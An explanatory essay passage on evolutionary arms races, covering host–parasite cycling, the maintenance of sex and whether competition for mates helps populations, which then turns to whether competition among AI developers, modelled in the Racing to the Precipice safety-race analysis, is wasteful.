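In some arms races, traits on both sides increase together. Rough-skinned newts in western North America carry a nerve poison, tetrodotoxin, in their skin, and garter snakes eat them. Frozen Evolution's *XVIII.4 Coevolution often resembles an arms race* uses the snakes' resistance to the poison as an illustration. Snakes that live among highly poisonous newts generally tolerate much more of it than snakes that don't, as expected if poison selects for resistance and resistance selects for more poison. In some places the snakes are currently so resistant that even the most poisonous local newts can't stop them.

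Other races run in cycles, and no trait needs to grow. Suppose hosts are either type A or type B, and each parasite can infect only one type. If 90 per cent of the hosts are type A, parasites that infect type A succeed in 90 per cent of their encounters, while those that infect type B succeed in 10 per cent. The parasites that infect type A become common, so type B hosts escape most infections and spread. The parasites that infect type B then spread too. Selection always ends up favouring the rarer hosts, but after many cycles neither type is any better than it was at the start.

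Veller and colleagues model such a contest as a game in which the winner of each encounter gets 1 and the loser gets 0. The total is always 1, so restraint could not leave both sides better off. Cycling is therefore not a wasteful race in itself, though it can become one if the hosts also devote resources to ever stronger defences.

Biologists can distinguish escalation from cycling with time-shift experiments, described in The Molecular Ecologist's *It takes all the sequencing you can do, just to keep up* (2019). Some organisms survive freezing or long dormancy, so experimenters can expose hosts from one time to parasites from another. If the race has been escalating, later parasites should infect the hosts better than earlier parasites do. If it has been cycling, parasites should do well against hosts that were common during or shortly before the parasites' own time, and parasites from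 the distant future should have no consistent advantage.

Water fleas and their bacterial parasites leave dormant eggs and spores in pond mud, where new layers bury the old ones. In 2007 Ellen Decaestecker and colleagues revived both from dated layers and exposed the water fleas to parasites from the same, earlier and later periods. The parasites were best at infecting water fleas of their own time, and their overall ability to infect changed little, which fits cycles of adaptation and counter-adaptation. But infections became steadily more harmful to their hosts. Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Running with the Red Queen*, conclude from natural cases that different forms of Red Queen evolution often operate at the same time.

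Cycling also requires that each type of parasite keep infecting the same types of host. *Temperature Alters Specificity in a Host–Parasite Interaction* describes substantial evidence for such contests, but notes that environmental change may alter which parasites can infect which hosts. A warm summer could therefore interrupt the cycle.

### Worms, bacteria and sex

Sex provides the best case that such races sustain something useful. In many species, mating with another individual, which biologists call outcrossing, has a large drawback because it produces males, which don't bear young. If half of the offspring are male, a lineage that reproduces without males can grow twice as fast. After ten generations, it would outnumber an outcrossing lineage by about a thousand to one, other things being equal. Outcrossing must therefore bring a large and continuing benefit.

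Rare types have an advantage when parasites adapt to common ones, and outcrossing keeps producing rare types by mixing the parents' genes. Morran, Schmidt and colleagues (2011) tested this idea in *Running with the Red Queen* using *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a small worm whose hermaphrodites can fertilise their own eggs or mate with males. They used worms that could only self-fertilise, worms that could only outcross, and ordinary worms that could do both. They kept five populations of each kind under each of three conditions: without harmful bacteria, with a fixed strain of the deadly bacterium *Serratia marcescens*, and with *Serratia* that could evolve alongside the worms. They selected for deadlier bacteria in the third condition by passing on only those from worms that died within 24 hours of exposure.

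Among the ordinary worms, outcrossing rose from 20 per cent to over 70 per cent in eight generations with either kind of *Serratia*. It stayed high for all 30 generations of the experiment when the bacteria kept evolving, but soon fell back to the level of worms never exposed to *Serratia* when the bacteria did not evolve. Both kinds of bacteria were equally new to the worms, so this is strong evidence that the continuing contest maintained outcrossing.

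The three kinds of worm fared very differently against evolving bacteria.

| Worms | Fate of the five populations | Death rate from current bacteria, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Only self-fertilise | All extinct within 20 generations | More than three times as high after 10 generations |
| Can do both | All survived | About the same after 30 generations |
| Only outcross | All survived | Lower after 30 generations |

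No self-fertilising population died out with the fixed strain or without *Serratia*. The bacteria's evolution destroyed them, because they didn't evolve any effective response.

Morran and colleagues cite supporting evidence from wild snails, among which sexual reproduction is more common where parasites are common and adapted to the local snails. But in an earlier experiment they cite, with the same species of worm and another coevolving pathogen, outcrossing didn't increase. They suggest the results differed because their own worms had more genetic variation or faced a deadlier pathogen. Cho, in *Parasite virulence and the maintenance of outcrossing*, found that moderately harmful coevolving parasites weren't enough to maintain obligate outcrossing. Many parasites are less deadly than *Serratia* was in Morran's experiment, so parasites may not fully explain sex.

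### Better at what, and for whom?

The ordinary worms fit both readings of the Red Queen. After 30 generations, the current bacteria killed about the same share of them as the original bacteria had killed of their ancestors, so their survival rate had not improved. But when Morran and colleagues exposed the ancestors to the current bacteria, a larger share of them died than of their descendants. The descendants had become better at resisting those bacteria, and they needed that resistance to survive as well as their ancestors had.

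Improvement against one opponent may be useless against others. Resistance to tetrodotoxin helps a garter snake eat newts but doesn't help it escape a hawk, and a host type that evades this year's parasites may be the most vulnerable to next year's. Likewise, computer programs evolved against each other may improve only at beating their current opponents.

Outcrossing is a more general ability, because it can also help worms adapt to dangers outside the race. It rose at first even with the fixed strain, so it can spread when a danger is new, even if the enemy isn't evolving. A population that has kept outcrossing because of its parasites may therefore be better prepared for a change in climate or food. That is the strongest support for the view that these races lead to improvement. Still, the worms kept producing males only because the bacteria kept evolving. Without the bacteria, they did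 better by mostly fertilising themselves.

The worms that could only outcross ended with a lower death rate than they started with, so they gained on the bacteria rather than merely holding their position. The self-fertilising worms died out, so a survey of only the survivors would miss them.

### When slower evolution pays

In all these contests, adapting faster helps. The opposite can be true in a mutualism, a relationship in which two species benefit each other but can still compete over how the benefits are divided. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, found that the slower-evolving species is likely to get more than its share.

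University of Washington's *In mutually beneficial relationship slowest evolving species gains upper hand* (2002) illustrates its idea with ants that protect caterpillars from parasites in return for sugary food. The caterpillars benefit from providing less food, and the ants from demanding more. If some ants quickly evolve to leave caterpillars that provide little, the caterpillars face pressure to provide more, but if the ants evolve slowly, they stay and the caterpillars can keep providing little.

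In their model, each species can play a generous or a demanding strategy. Here is the game with one possible set of payoffs to the species in the row.

| | Partner generous | Partner demanding |
|---|---|---|
| **Generous** | 1.5 | 1 |
| **Demanding** | 2 | 0 |

The two species evolve until one is demanding and the other is generous, and each does better as the demanding one. If a fraction *g* of the partner species is generous, a demanding individual gets 2*g* on average and a generous one gets 1.5*g* + (1 − *g*). A demanding individual therefore does better than a generous one only if *g* is above two thirds.

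Suppose that half of each species is generous at first. Individuals of both species then do better by being generous, and the faster species becomes generous sooner. Once more than two thirds of the faster species is generous, individuals of the slower species do better by being demanding. In the end, the slower species gets 2 and the faster one gets 1. If the difference in speed is extreme, the slower species gets the better deal from two thirds of all possible starting points.

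This depends on the payoffs. If two generous partners got only 0.5 each, being demanding would be the better strategy once 40 per cent of the partner species was generous. The slower species would then get the better deal from only 40 per cent of starting points. Veller and colleagues point out that Bergstrom and Lachmann's result requires two generous partners to get more than 1 each. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, also found that rewards between partners, or differences in their payoffs or numbers, can switch which side has the advantage.

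Over longer periods, rare mutations can move a partnership from one stable outcome to the other. Veller and colleagues found that the starting point then no longer matters and some of the results reverse. Weaker selection or a smaller population becomes an advantage when two generous partners get little, and a disadvantage when they get a lot. Longer generations no longer help or harm either side, so an advantage that comes only from breeding slowly is temporary in this model.

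Even where slower evolution is an advantage, Bergstrom doesn't expect natural selection to favour it for that reason. Species in mutually beneficial partnerships can also evolve quickly. *Comparative genomics reveals convergent rates of evolution in ant–plant mutualisms* (Rubin and Moreau, 2016) compared three ant species that depend on partnerships with plants to four related species that don't, and found faster evolution throughout the genomes of the partner ants. This doesn't contradict Bergstrom and Lachmann's model, which predicts how two partners divide the benefits, not how fast they evolve. To test the model, biologists would also have to measure what each partner gains.

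## Whether competition for mates harms or helps populations

Worms that could only fertilise themselves died out when the bacteria attacking them kept evolving, so for that species the benefits of producing males outweighed the drawbacks. Competition among males for mates may also help a population, because if the losers are mostly males with harmful mutations, the next generation inherits fewer of those mutations. But competing males can kill each other and injure females, which may leave a population smaller and more likely to die out. Biologists judge the overall result by how large the population is, how long it lasts, and its population fitness, which is the average absolute fitness of its members.

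### Removing mutations at the expense of males

Every population carries a mutation load, the burden of harmful mutations that selection has not yet removed. Removing these mutations through males reduces the number of young much less than removing them through females. When a male in poor condition fails to mate, another male usually fertilises the females instead, but when a female in poor condition lays fewer eggs, no other female makes up the loss.

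*Stronger net selection on males across animals* (2021) sets out the theory, which the biologists Whitlock and Agrawal developed from earlier work by Haldane. Suppose that mutation turns a fraction μ of the copies of a gene into a harmful version each generation. One harmful copy lowers a female's reproductive success by a fraction *f* and a male's by a fraction *m*. Half of the copies are in each sex, so selection removes a fraction *s* = (*f* + *m*)/2 of the harmful ones per generation. Their frequency settles at μ/*s*, where removal balances mutation. Each female has two copies of the gene, so the average female loses a fraction

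*L* = 2μ*f*/*s*

of her reproductive success. If the mutation harms both sexes equally, this is 2μ however severe the harm, because worse mutations are rarer in proportion. If it is three times as harmful to males, *s* is 2*f* and the loss to females falls by half.

Over a whole genome, the benefit can be large. Suppose each offspring has one new harmful mutation on average and the effects of different mutations multiply. If mutations harm both sexes equally, females leave 37 per cent as many young as they would without mutations. If mutations harm males three times as much as females, females leave 61 per cent as many. Some biologists have proposed that this benefit helps to explain why sexual reproduction persists. Under these assumptions, it would fully offset the disadvantage of producing males only if mutations harmed males about 5.5 times as much as females.

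The theory requires selection to be stronger on males, and there is some evidence that it is. *Stronger net selection on males across animals* compares genetic differences among males with those among females, using 101 pairs of estimates from 26 species. Larger genetic differences give selection more to act on. Genetic differences in reproductive success were larger among males, but only in species where animals have several mates. Genetic differences in lifespan showed no such pattern. The data included few monogamous species, so the comparison between mating systems is tentative.

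The same mutations must also harm both sexes. If a gene makes males more competitive but females less fertile, competition among males spreads it and lowers females' average fertility.

### How competing males do harm

Competition for mates can shorten males' lives. *Sexual selection drives sex difference in adult life expectancy* (Staerk, Conde and colleagues, 2025) links this competition to the gap in adult life expectancy between the sexes in mammals and birds. Where males provide only sperm, their deaths matter little to the population unless it is so small that losing a few males could leave females without mates.

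Harm to females reduces the number of young more directly. Biologists have linked males' mating behaviour to deaths of females in elephant seals, feral sheep, waterfowl and common lizards. A male can gain from an extra mating even if it shortens the female's life, as long as she produces his young first. The contest among males can therefore harm females, who are not competing in it.

Temperature can affect how much harm males do. *Temperature can reverse sexual conflict, facilitating population growth* (2025) describes an experiment with seed beetles, whose males harass females and wound them during mating. Living constantly with males lowered females' fitness at 28 and 32 °C, but living with one male at 24 °C raised it by about 14 per cent.

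Genes that help males compete for mates can also reduce the fitness of females that inherit them, even without contact between the sexes. In broad-horned beetles, natural selection that shrank males' exaggerated sexual traits also raised female fitness. When a few males father most of the young, more of the next generation are half-siblings, so the population becomes inbred sooner.

### The average of 65 experiments

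*Meta-analytic evidence that sexual selection improves population fitness* (Cally, Stuart-Fox and Holman, 2019) combined 459 results from 65 experiments on animals such as flies, beetles, mites, mice and guppies to find out which effects are usually larger. In each experiment, researchers changed the strength of competition among males, let the populations reproduce for one or more generations, and then measured something related to fitness. Just over half of the results came from experiments that removed competition by pairing each female with one male at random. Many of the rest came from experiments that changed the ratio of males to females.

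The table gives the average effects in standard deviations. A positive number means that the population did better with more competition among males.

| Measure | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Directly related to population fitness, such as number of offspring or extinction rate | 0.13 |
| Indirectly related, such as lifespan or males' mating success | 0.24 |
| Unclear relationship, such as body size | 0.21 |
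| Immunity | −0.42 |

The average effect was therefore positive, but weakest on the measures that matter most to a population. If a trait follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.13 means that the average animal from a population with competition does better than 55 per cent of those from a population without it. Under one of the two statistical methods that Cally and colleagues used, the result for direct measures was consistent with no effect. Small studies that found large benefits were also more common than expected, perhaps because small studies that found no benefit were less likely to be published.

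Females benefited more than males, especially in populations that evolved under stress, such as on a food they were poorly adapted to. The average effect in these populations was about 0.4 for females and close to zero for males, compared with about 0.3 and 0.2 in benign conditions. Under long-standing conditions, selection may have already spread the genes that suit both sexes. This would leave mostly variation that helps one sex and harms the other. In new conditions, more of the variation would affect both sexes in the same way, so selection among males would improve females too.

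The results varied far more than chance would explain, mostly because the studies differed. The average is evidence that competition can improve a population, but it is a poor predictor of the effect on any particular species.

### Harmful mutations in beetles and flies

The strongest experimental evidence for a benefit comes from red flour beetles. Researchers kept three lines in which each of 20 females had one male, and three in which each of 12 females had five males. Small populations lose genetic variation by chance, at a rate that depends on their effective size, 4*FM*/(*F* + *M*), where *F* and *M* are the numbers of breeding females and males. The effective size was 40 in both kinds of line, so the researchers could change the competition among males without changing the expected rate of inbreeding.

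In a 2015 study, Lumley and colleagues took families from these lines, and from others with different sex ratios, and mated brothers with sisters for up to 20 generations. Inbreeding makes an animal much more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful mutation, and many such mutations do little damage in a single copy. No family from a line with weak competition lasted beyond the tenth generation, while some families from lines with strong competition were still reproducing after 20.

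Pointer, Nash and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual selection purges mutation load, but not overall genetic diversity*, looked for the mutations themselves. After 156 generations (15 years), they sequenced the genomes of 84 beetles, half from each mating regime. For each beetle, they divided the number of mutations that change a protein by the number that leave proteins unchanged. Beetles from the lines with five males per female had relatively fewer mutations that probably damage a protein. The reduction was greatest for mutations that cut a protein short, which are usually the most harmful. The two regimes did not differ in mutations that proteins probably tolerate.

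Overall genetic diversity was also the same in both regimes, so competition had removed harmful mutations without making the beetles more inbred. But on the X chromosome, the lines with more competition had slightly more mutations that cut proteins short.

Pointer and colleagues then used these counts to explain how long the inbred families had survived in the earlier experiment. Mutation load predicted extinction better than the mating regime did, and adding the regime to a statistical model that already included the load did not improve the model. This fits the theory that competition protects a population by reducing its load. But the families came from only six lines, so the analysis used only six values of the load, and another difference between the lines could have produced the same pattern. The researchers also measured the load about 100 generations after the extinction test.

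A larger limitation is that the test left out the harm competition does while it is happening. Each inbred female had only her brother as a mate, so no males fought over her or harassed her. The experiment shows that past competition had improved the beetles' genes, but not whether a population with continuing competition would do better overall.

The benefit may also be smaller in large populations. Relatives often mate in small populations, so even males that weren't deliberately inbred may have two copies of a harmful mutation and lose contests because of it. In a large population, most of these mutations stay hidden in single copies. Pointer and colleagues accept that their result may be limited to small populations, though these are also the ones most at risk of extinction.

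Fruit flies gave a less favourable result. In *Sexual selection, genomic evolution and population fitness in Drosophila pseudoobscura*, Leigh, Thorpe and colleagues (2025) studied lines kept for about 200 generations with either six males per female or only one (monogamy). Both groups had almost the same total number of protein-changing mutations. Competition seemed to reduce the share of harmful variants on two chromosomes, but on the X chromosome that share fell more in the monogamous lines.

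The flies from the competitive lines did have fewer transposable elements, stretches of DNA that copy themselves into new places in the genome and can damage genes there. Leigh and colleagues had not expected such a clear difference. They had no DNA from the flies that founded the lines, so they had to identify new mutations by comparing the flies' DNA with a standard genome, and may have missed small differences in mutation load.

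Their lines had fairly large effective populations, which could explain why competition removed fewer mutations than in the beetles. Earlier studies of the same lines had also found disadvantages. Flies from the competitive lines took longer to develop and were more vulnerable to starvation and drying out, and their males were better at stopping females from mating again.

*Experimental Evolution Under Biased Sex Ratios* (2026) reports no clear benefit from competition for mates in bulb mites kept for 28 generations with an excess of either males or females. The two groups did not differ in the number of eggs females laid, in how badly inbreeding affected them, or in the loss of rare, probably harmful mutations. Contrary to expectation, males from lines with more males were less harmful to females than males from lines with more females.

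### Mites with and without weapons

The soil mite *Sancassania berlesei* has two kinds of male. Fighters kill rivals with a thickened third pair of legs, while scramblers have no weapons. In *Sexual Selection Associated With an Aggressive Male Phenotype Reduces Population Size*, Pandey, Porwal and colleagues (2026) set up 16 populations, half with enough food for about 150 adults and half with enough for about 40. After 58 days they began replacing newly emerged males with males from a separate stock, using only fighters in some populations and only scramblers in the others.

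Populations with fighters were on average 52 per cent smaller. The number of females fell almost immediately after the fighters arrived, so the males were not only killing each other. Earlier research had found that fighters sometimes kill and eat females when food is scarce.

On day 82, the researchers heated all the populations to 40 °C for 90 hours. The large populations with fighters lost about 40 per cent of their adults, while the large ones with scramblers lost less than 1 per cent. Small populations lost about 42 per cent, whichever kind of male they had. Twelve days later, the populations with scramblers had generally returned to their earlier size, but those with fighters had not.

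Females from the populations with fighters laid about twice as many eggs as the others, probably because fewer mites were sharing the food. Judged only by eggs per female, the fighters would have seemed beneficial. In crowded populations like these, the harm appears as fewer mites.

The experiment probably overstates the harm in nature. The fighters from the stock were better fed and larger than those that grew up in the populations, and the females had nowhere to hide. The constant supply of new males also prevented lasting genetic change, so the populations could not benefit from losing harmful mutations.

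Porwal, Parrett and colleagues (2025), in *Fighting Through the Heat*, gave the same species that chance. Young males are less likely to become fighters if they smell a dense colony, so the researchers used the smell to reduce fighters from about 64 to 40 per cent of males without selecting for different genes. They started each generation with about 50 young mites in each of 42 populations, and exposed 30 of them to a heatwave every generation.

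At first, more mites survived where fighters were less common, because fewer males died in fights. Survival of the young then fell in both groups as the mites became more inbred, but it fell faster where fighters were less common. By the eighth generation, those populations had largely lost their early lead. Porwal and colleagues suggest that fighting had removed harmful mutations that inbreeding exposed, although they didn't sequence the mites to check. Heatwaves killed more females than males, but they did no more damage where fighters were common than where they were less common.

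Three populations died out, all among the 15 with heatwaves and fewer fighters. None of the 15 with heatwaves and more fighters did. This is weak evidence that fighters prevent extinction, because if fighters made no difference, all three extinctions would still fall in the same group 22 per cent of the time. With twice as many populations and the same proportions, the chance would be about 2 per cent.

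Over a longer period, the genetic effects of weapons looked mostly positive. Pandey, Piekarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Life History Consequences of the Prevalence of Aggressive Males Carrying Costly Weapons*, bred some lines of this mite from fighters and others from scramblers for 25 generations. When they mated females from both kinds of line with males from the same stock, the females from fighter lines laid more eggs early in life. Both sexes also matured sooner in the fighter lines. But the fighter lines survived heat no better. Their faster development may also be an adaptation to a dangerous life rather than a sign of fewer harmful mutations.

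The bulb mite *Rhizoglyphus robini* responded in the opposite way to similar selection. Females from its fighter lines laid fewer eggs, and in another experiment its fighter lines were more likely to die out as the temperature slowly rose. Whether a male bulb mite grows weapons depends mostly on his genes, while in *Sancassania* it depends mostly on his surroundings. Pandey and colleagues suggest that the part of the bulb mite's genome that controls the weapons also contains variants that harm females, which could explain how the same kind of weapon can help one species and harm a close relative.

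### Extinction in the fossil record

Species last for millions of years, far longer than any experiment. The best evidence on that timescale comes from ostracods, small crustaceans with a hinged shell. In one group, males have longer shells than females, with room for large copulatory organs and a muscular sperm pump, so palaeontologists can tell the sexes apart in fossils.

In *High male sexual investment as a driver of extinction in fossil ostracods*, Martins, Puckett and colleagues (2018) compared 93 ostracod species from the last 18 million years of the Cretaceous, about 84 to 66 million years ago. They used the difference in size and shape between the sexes to estimate how much males invested in reproduction. The species with the highest investment had an estimated extinction rate of 0.64 per million years, compared with 0.06 for those with the lowest. At these rates, a species has an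 expected lifetime of 1.6 million years at the highest investment and 15.5 million years at the lowest.

The difference remained when Martins and colleagues allowed for how widespread each species was and which family it belonged to, and fossils from a site several hundred kilometres away gave similar results. If the benefit of removing harmful mutations outweighed the harm from high investment in the long run, the species with high investment should have lasted longer. But those species may have differed from the others in some way that isn't visible in the fossils. The males' large shells were probably neither weapons nor displays, so the result is evidence about competition between males' sperm and may not apply to antlers or tails.

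The pattern was less simple across the mass extinction that ended the Cretaceous. Martins, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Shifts In Sexual Dimorphism Across a Mass Extinction In Ostracods*, found that species with very high and very low male investment both became rarer. The shift away from high investment came largely from evolution within surviving groups, so the extinction of the most extreme species can't alone explain it.

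Comparisons of living species also give inconsistent results. Among antelopes and their relatives, species with larger horns are at greater risk of extinction, but a wider study of mammals found no effect of sexual selection. These comparisons generally use substitutes for extinction, such as conservation status, that also reflect hunting and habitat loss.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Lumley and colleagues stopped the competition before testing its genetic effects. In the mite experiment with replaced males, the researchers measured the harm from competition while preventing genetic effects from building up. Both results can therefore be right, but neither experiment measured the balance between the two effects.

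That balance probably changes with time. A fighter can kill a female as soon as he matures, but selection takes generations to remove harmful mutations. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that weapons immediately halve the number of young, and that losing harmful mutations then raises the number by 2 per cent each generation. The population would need 35 generations to recover. It may never recover fully, because the males keep doing harm, while the improvement stops once new mutations arise as fast as selection removes them.

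Population size affects both the benefits and the harms of competition for mates. Small populations have the most to gain from losing the harmful mutations that inbreeding exposes, but they are also the most likely to die out if a few females are killed or a few males father all the young. Large populations can survive more deaths, and competition among males may help them adapt faster to new conditions.

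Stress can also increase either the benefits or the harms of competition for mates. When food is poor for many generations, selection has time to spread better genes, which fits the larger benefits that Cally and colleagues found for females under stress. A few days of extreme heat leave almost no time for this, so a population already reduced by fighting may have fewer survivors.

Weapons that kill females probably harm a population more than ornaments that burden only the males that grow them, particularly if the ornaments also signal quality. But the flour beetles and fruit flies in these experiments have no large ornaments, so the results don't show whether a peacock's train helps or harms peafowl.

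A decisive experiment would let the benefits and the harm build up in the same populations. *Sancassania* mites would suit it, because researchers can reduce the number of fighters using smell alone. They could keep populations of tens and of thousands for at least 50 generations, with many or few fighters, with or without heatwaves, and without adding outside males. At intervals, they would rear a sample from every population for one generation without fighters. Differences between these samples would show the genetic effects, while the difference between a sample and its parent population would show the continuing harm. Sequencing could show whether harmful mutations had disappeared. With about 30 populations under each set of conditions, the experiment could also detect a moderate difference in extinction rates, though all its results would come from one species of mite.

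### Fitter populations and better lives

Even if competition raised a population's fitness, it could still make the animals' lives worse. Competition removes harmful mutations because males that carry them fail to breed, and some *Sancassania* males fail because a rival kills them. Females in later generations benefit by inheriting better genes, but the animals injured are those alive during the contest. Conversely, a fall in population can leave the survivors with more food. The experiments recorded deaths, development and eggs, but not how injury, harassment or hunger otherwise affected the animals.

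## Whether the race among AI developers is a wasteful race

Fighting among male mites kills females but may also remove harmful mutations over many generations, so the fighting alone doesn't show whether a population is better off with it. Similarly, AI companies spend heavily to outdo each other, but that alone doesn't show whether their competition is wasteful. Some writers expect it to leave everyone worse off, while others expect it to produce cheap and useful technology. Who is right depends on what the companies compete for and how their competition affects everyone else.

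### Two views of competition

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argued in his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) that competition tends to destroy whatever doesn't help anyone compete. Suppose that people compete for some quality X, and one of them finds a way to get more X by giving up something else of value. Alexander writes that those who "throw some other value under the bus" prosper and those who refuse die out. Once every survivor has made the same sacrifice, they rank about where they did at the start, but "everyone's absolute status is worse than before". The process then repeats with another value, until nothing is left to give up.

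AI companies might compete to release more capable models sooner, and give up a month of safety testing to do it. A company that skips this testing gets ahead, but if all of them skip it, none gains on the others and all the models are less tested.

Alexander's argument has the same structure as the payoff table in the first section, but its end point is more extreme. In the two-tree game, both trees stop at 10 metres with half of their energy left. A competitor gives something up completely only if losing it does the competitor no harm. A company will lose customers if its untested product fails, so it has some reason to test. It has much less reason to prevent harm to people who will never buy from it. The argument is therefore strongest for values whose loss harms someone other than the competitor.

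In a later Slate Star Codex post, *Studies On Slack* (2020), Alexander expects the best results somewhere between total competition and none. He points out that eyes would never evolve without competition, because the few individuals that happened to have them would not spread.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume wholly selfish behaviour, and that people who were only 95 per cent selfish could do much better. In the two-tree game, if each tree counted a unit of the other's income as worth a twentieth of a unit of its own, both would stop at 9.5 metres instead of 10 and keep 27.4 units instead of 25. Slight kindness therefore brings only a small gain in this game. It could help more if it made competitors willing to agree on limits and keep to them.

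The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI companies, takes the opposite view of competition. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he writes that technology and markets together make "natural selection work for us in the realm of ideas". In his account, the best ideas win, combine into better ones and become products. He argues that a sale happens only if buyer and seller both benefit, and that a seller who fails to please buyers has to change or leave the market. He calls markets "positive sum, not zero sum" and measures their success by falling prices. Effective accelerationists, who want AI and other technologies to develop as fast as possible, make similar arguments.

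On this view, buyers choose among companies as bees choose among flowers, rewarding those that serve them best. Trees competing for light have no such chooser to serve. But choosers can select only for what they notice and care about. The orchid *Cryptostylis* attracts insects and gives them nothing, and a company can attract customers with a product that is bad for them. Even well-informed customers may not care whether the product harms strangers.

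### What the developers compete for

The capability of an AI model is partly a positional trait, like a stag's antlers, because some of its value to the developer depends on how it compares with rivals' models. A company wins customers from its rivals only if its model is better or cheaper than theirs, and only one company can be first to reach a given capability. If all of them improve at the same rate, their market shares stay the same.

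A model that finds a bug in a program is useful to the programmer no matter how good other models are. Customers who get more from AI may also spend more on it, so AI companies can all grow at once. Trees competing for sunlight can't all gain light at once, because the amount that falls on them is fixed.

Most AI capabilities help a developer compete with its rivals and also give customers useful products. If all the developers had moved at half the speed, they might have finished in the same order and saved a great deal of money, but their customers would have waited longer for those products. Some developers' calls for everyone to slow down are consistent with this, because a competitor in a wasteful race gains if everyone slows down together.

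Total investment alone doesn't show how much of the race among AI developers is waste. In the graded contest of the first section, five rivals competing for a fixed prize would together spend four fifths of its value, but that contest produces nothing except a winner. An AI company's data centre can serve customers whether or not the company wins. But several companies may also each pay to train models that do nearly the same things. To measure the waste, an economist would need to know how much of the spending only keeps a company level with its rivals.

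### What outsiders gain

Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 per cent of its economic value, and the rest goes to society. If AI is similar, society would still get most of its value even if competition consumed all of the developers' profits.

If each metre of a tree's height in the two-tree game also gives other species *g* units of benefit, the best height for trees and outsiders together is 2*g* metres. The trees still grow to 10 metres, because they gain nothing from this benefit. That is too high if *g* is less than 5 and too low if *g* is more than 5. A tree takes 5 units from its rival by growing one metre, so the contest goes too far when a further step takes more from rivals than it gives to outsiders, and stops too soon when it takes less. Andreessen and Alexander could accept this same game and disagree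 only about the size of *g*.

Nordhaus's figure suggests that *g* is large, but it covers the whole value of a technology, and a race often only makes the technology arrive sooner. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an AI system will be worth 100 units a year to its users for 20 years, and that racing delivers it six months sooner. The race then adds 50 units to a total of 2,000. If it also adds more than about a 2.5 per cent chance of losing the whole benefit in a disaster, users are worse off. Acceleration may also cause deaths, a possibility Andreessen leaves out when he argues that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives".

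Evidence from programming suggests that users of AI have gained less than their increased activity implies. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match. An increase of 30 per cent is still large, and downloads don't measure improvements to existing programs or software that companies write for themselves. But people have limited time to try new software, so some of the extra releases may only draw attention away from other software makers. In that case, a race among AI developers could set off further races among their customers.

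Competition can also benefit buyers by lowering prices. When several companies can offer the same capability, each can win customers by charging less. The buyer's saving is an absolute gain because it doesn't depend on what anyone else pays. It may come partly out of the developers' profits, which would make the race worse for them even as it helps their customers.

### What outsiders pay

People who buy no AI are already paying for some of the race, because data centres need the same memory chips as phones and computers. In a forecast that Android Authority reported in December 2026, the market researcher IDC said that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available memory capacity. IDC expected the average smartphone price to rise by about 29 per cent in 2026, and the number of phones priced under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

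Not all of this is waste, because part of a higher price is a transfer from phone buyers to chip makers, and the memory may do more good in a data centre than in a phone. But people who can no longer afford a phone are worse off even though they took no part in the race, and they may not be the people who gain from better AI.

Higher prices slow the race a little because AI companies pay them too, but harm that falls only on others doesn't slow it. Suppose that in the two-tree game each metre of height also does 3 units of harm to bystanders. The harm doesn't reduce either tree's income, so another metre is worth as much to a tree as before, and both still grow to 10 metres. Each keeps 25 units, while the bystanders lose 60. The combined total is −10 units, when it would have been 100 if neither tree had grown. The trees would grow to the same height even if each metre did 30 units of harm.

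The table combines this case with the earlier ones, in which outsiders gain.

| Effect of each metre on outsiders | Best height for all together | Height the trees reach | Total at the best height | Total at the height reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 8 | 16 m | 10 m | 228 | 210 |
| Gain of 5 | 10 m | 10 m | 150 | 150 |
| Gain of 2 | 4 m | 10 m | 108 | 90 |
| Loss of 3 | 0 m | 10 m | 100 | −10 |

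If each tree bore the harm it did, a metre of height would be worth only 2 units to it, and both would stop growing at 4 metres.

The largest gap in the comparison between forests and AI is in who bears the harm. A tree has to grow its own wood, so the drawbacks of height eventually stop it from growing taller. An AI company pays for its computers and staff, and may lose customers or face lawsuits if its product causes an accident. But if a powerful AI system caused a disaster, most of the victims would be outsiders, and the company could lose no more than everything it had, so the larger the disaster, the smaller the share of the harm it would bear. The comparison with forests therefore gives no reason to expect that danger to the public would stop an AI race by itself.

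### A race in which safety slows a team down

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

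A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind whose AI succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ on average. But it may have been going to win anyway, and in that case it has only made a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/*n* on average. The two are equal when

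*s* = μ/(*en*),

and when this exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety.

With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams each choose 1/5, and the chance is 80 per cent. A team in a larger race gains as much by cutting safety as it would in a smaller one, but its own AI is less likely to be the one that causes the disaster, so it cuts more.

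In the model, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. If the teams know everything about each other, the most capable team always wins, but the runner-up limits how careful it can be. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability and *e* the enmity between teams. If the leader's safety is above Δ/*e*, the runner-up does better by cutting its own safety enough to overtake, so the leader stays at Δ/*e*. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety is only 20 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1.

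| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
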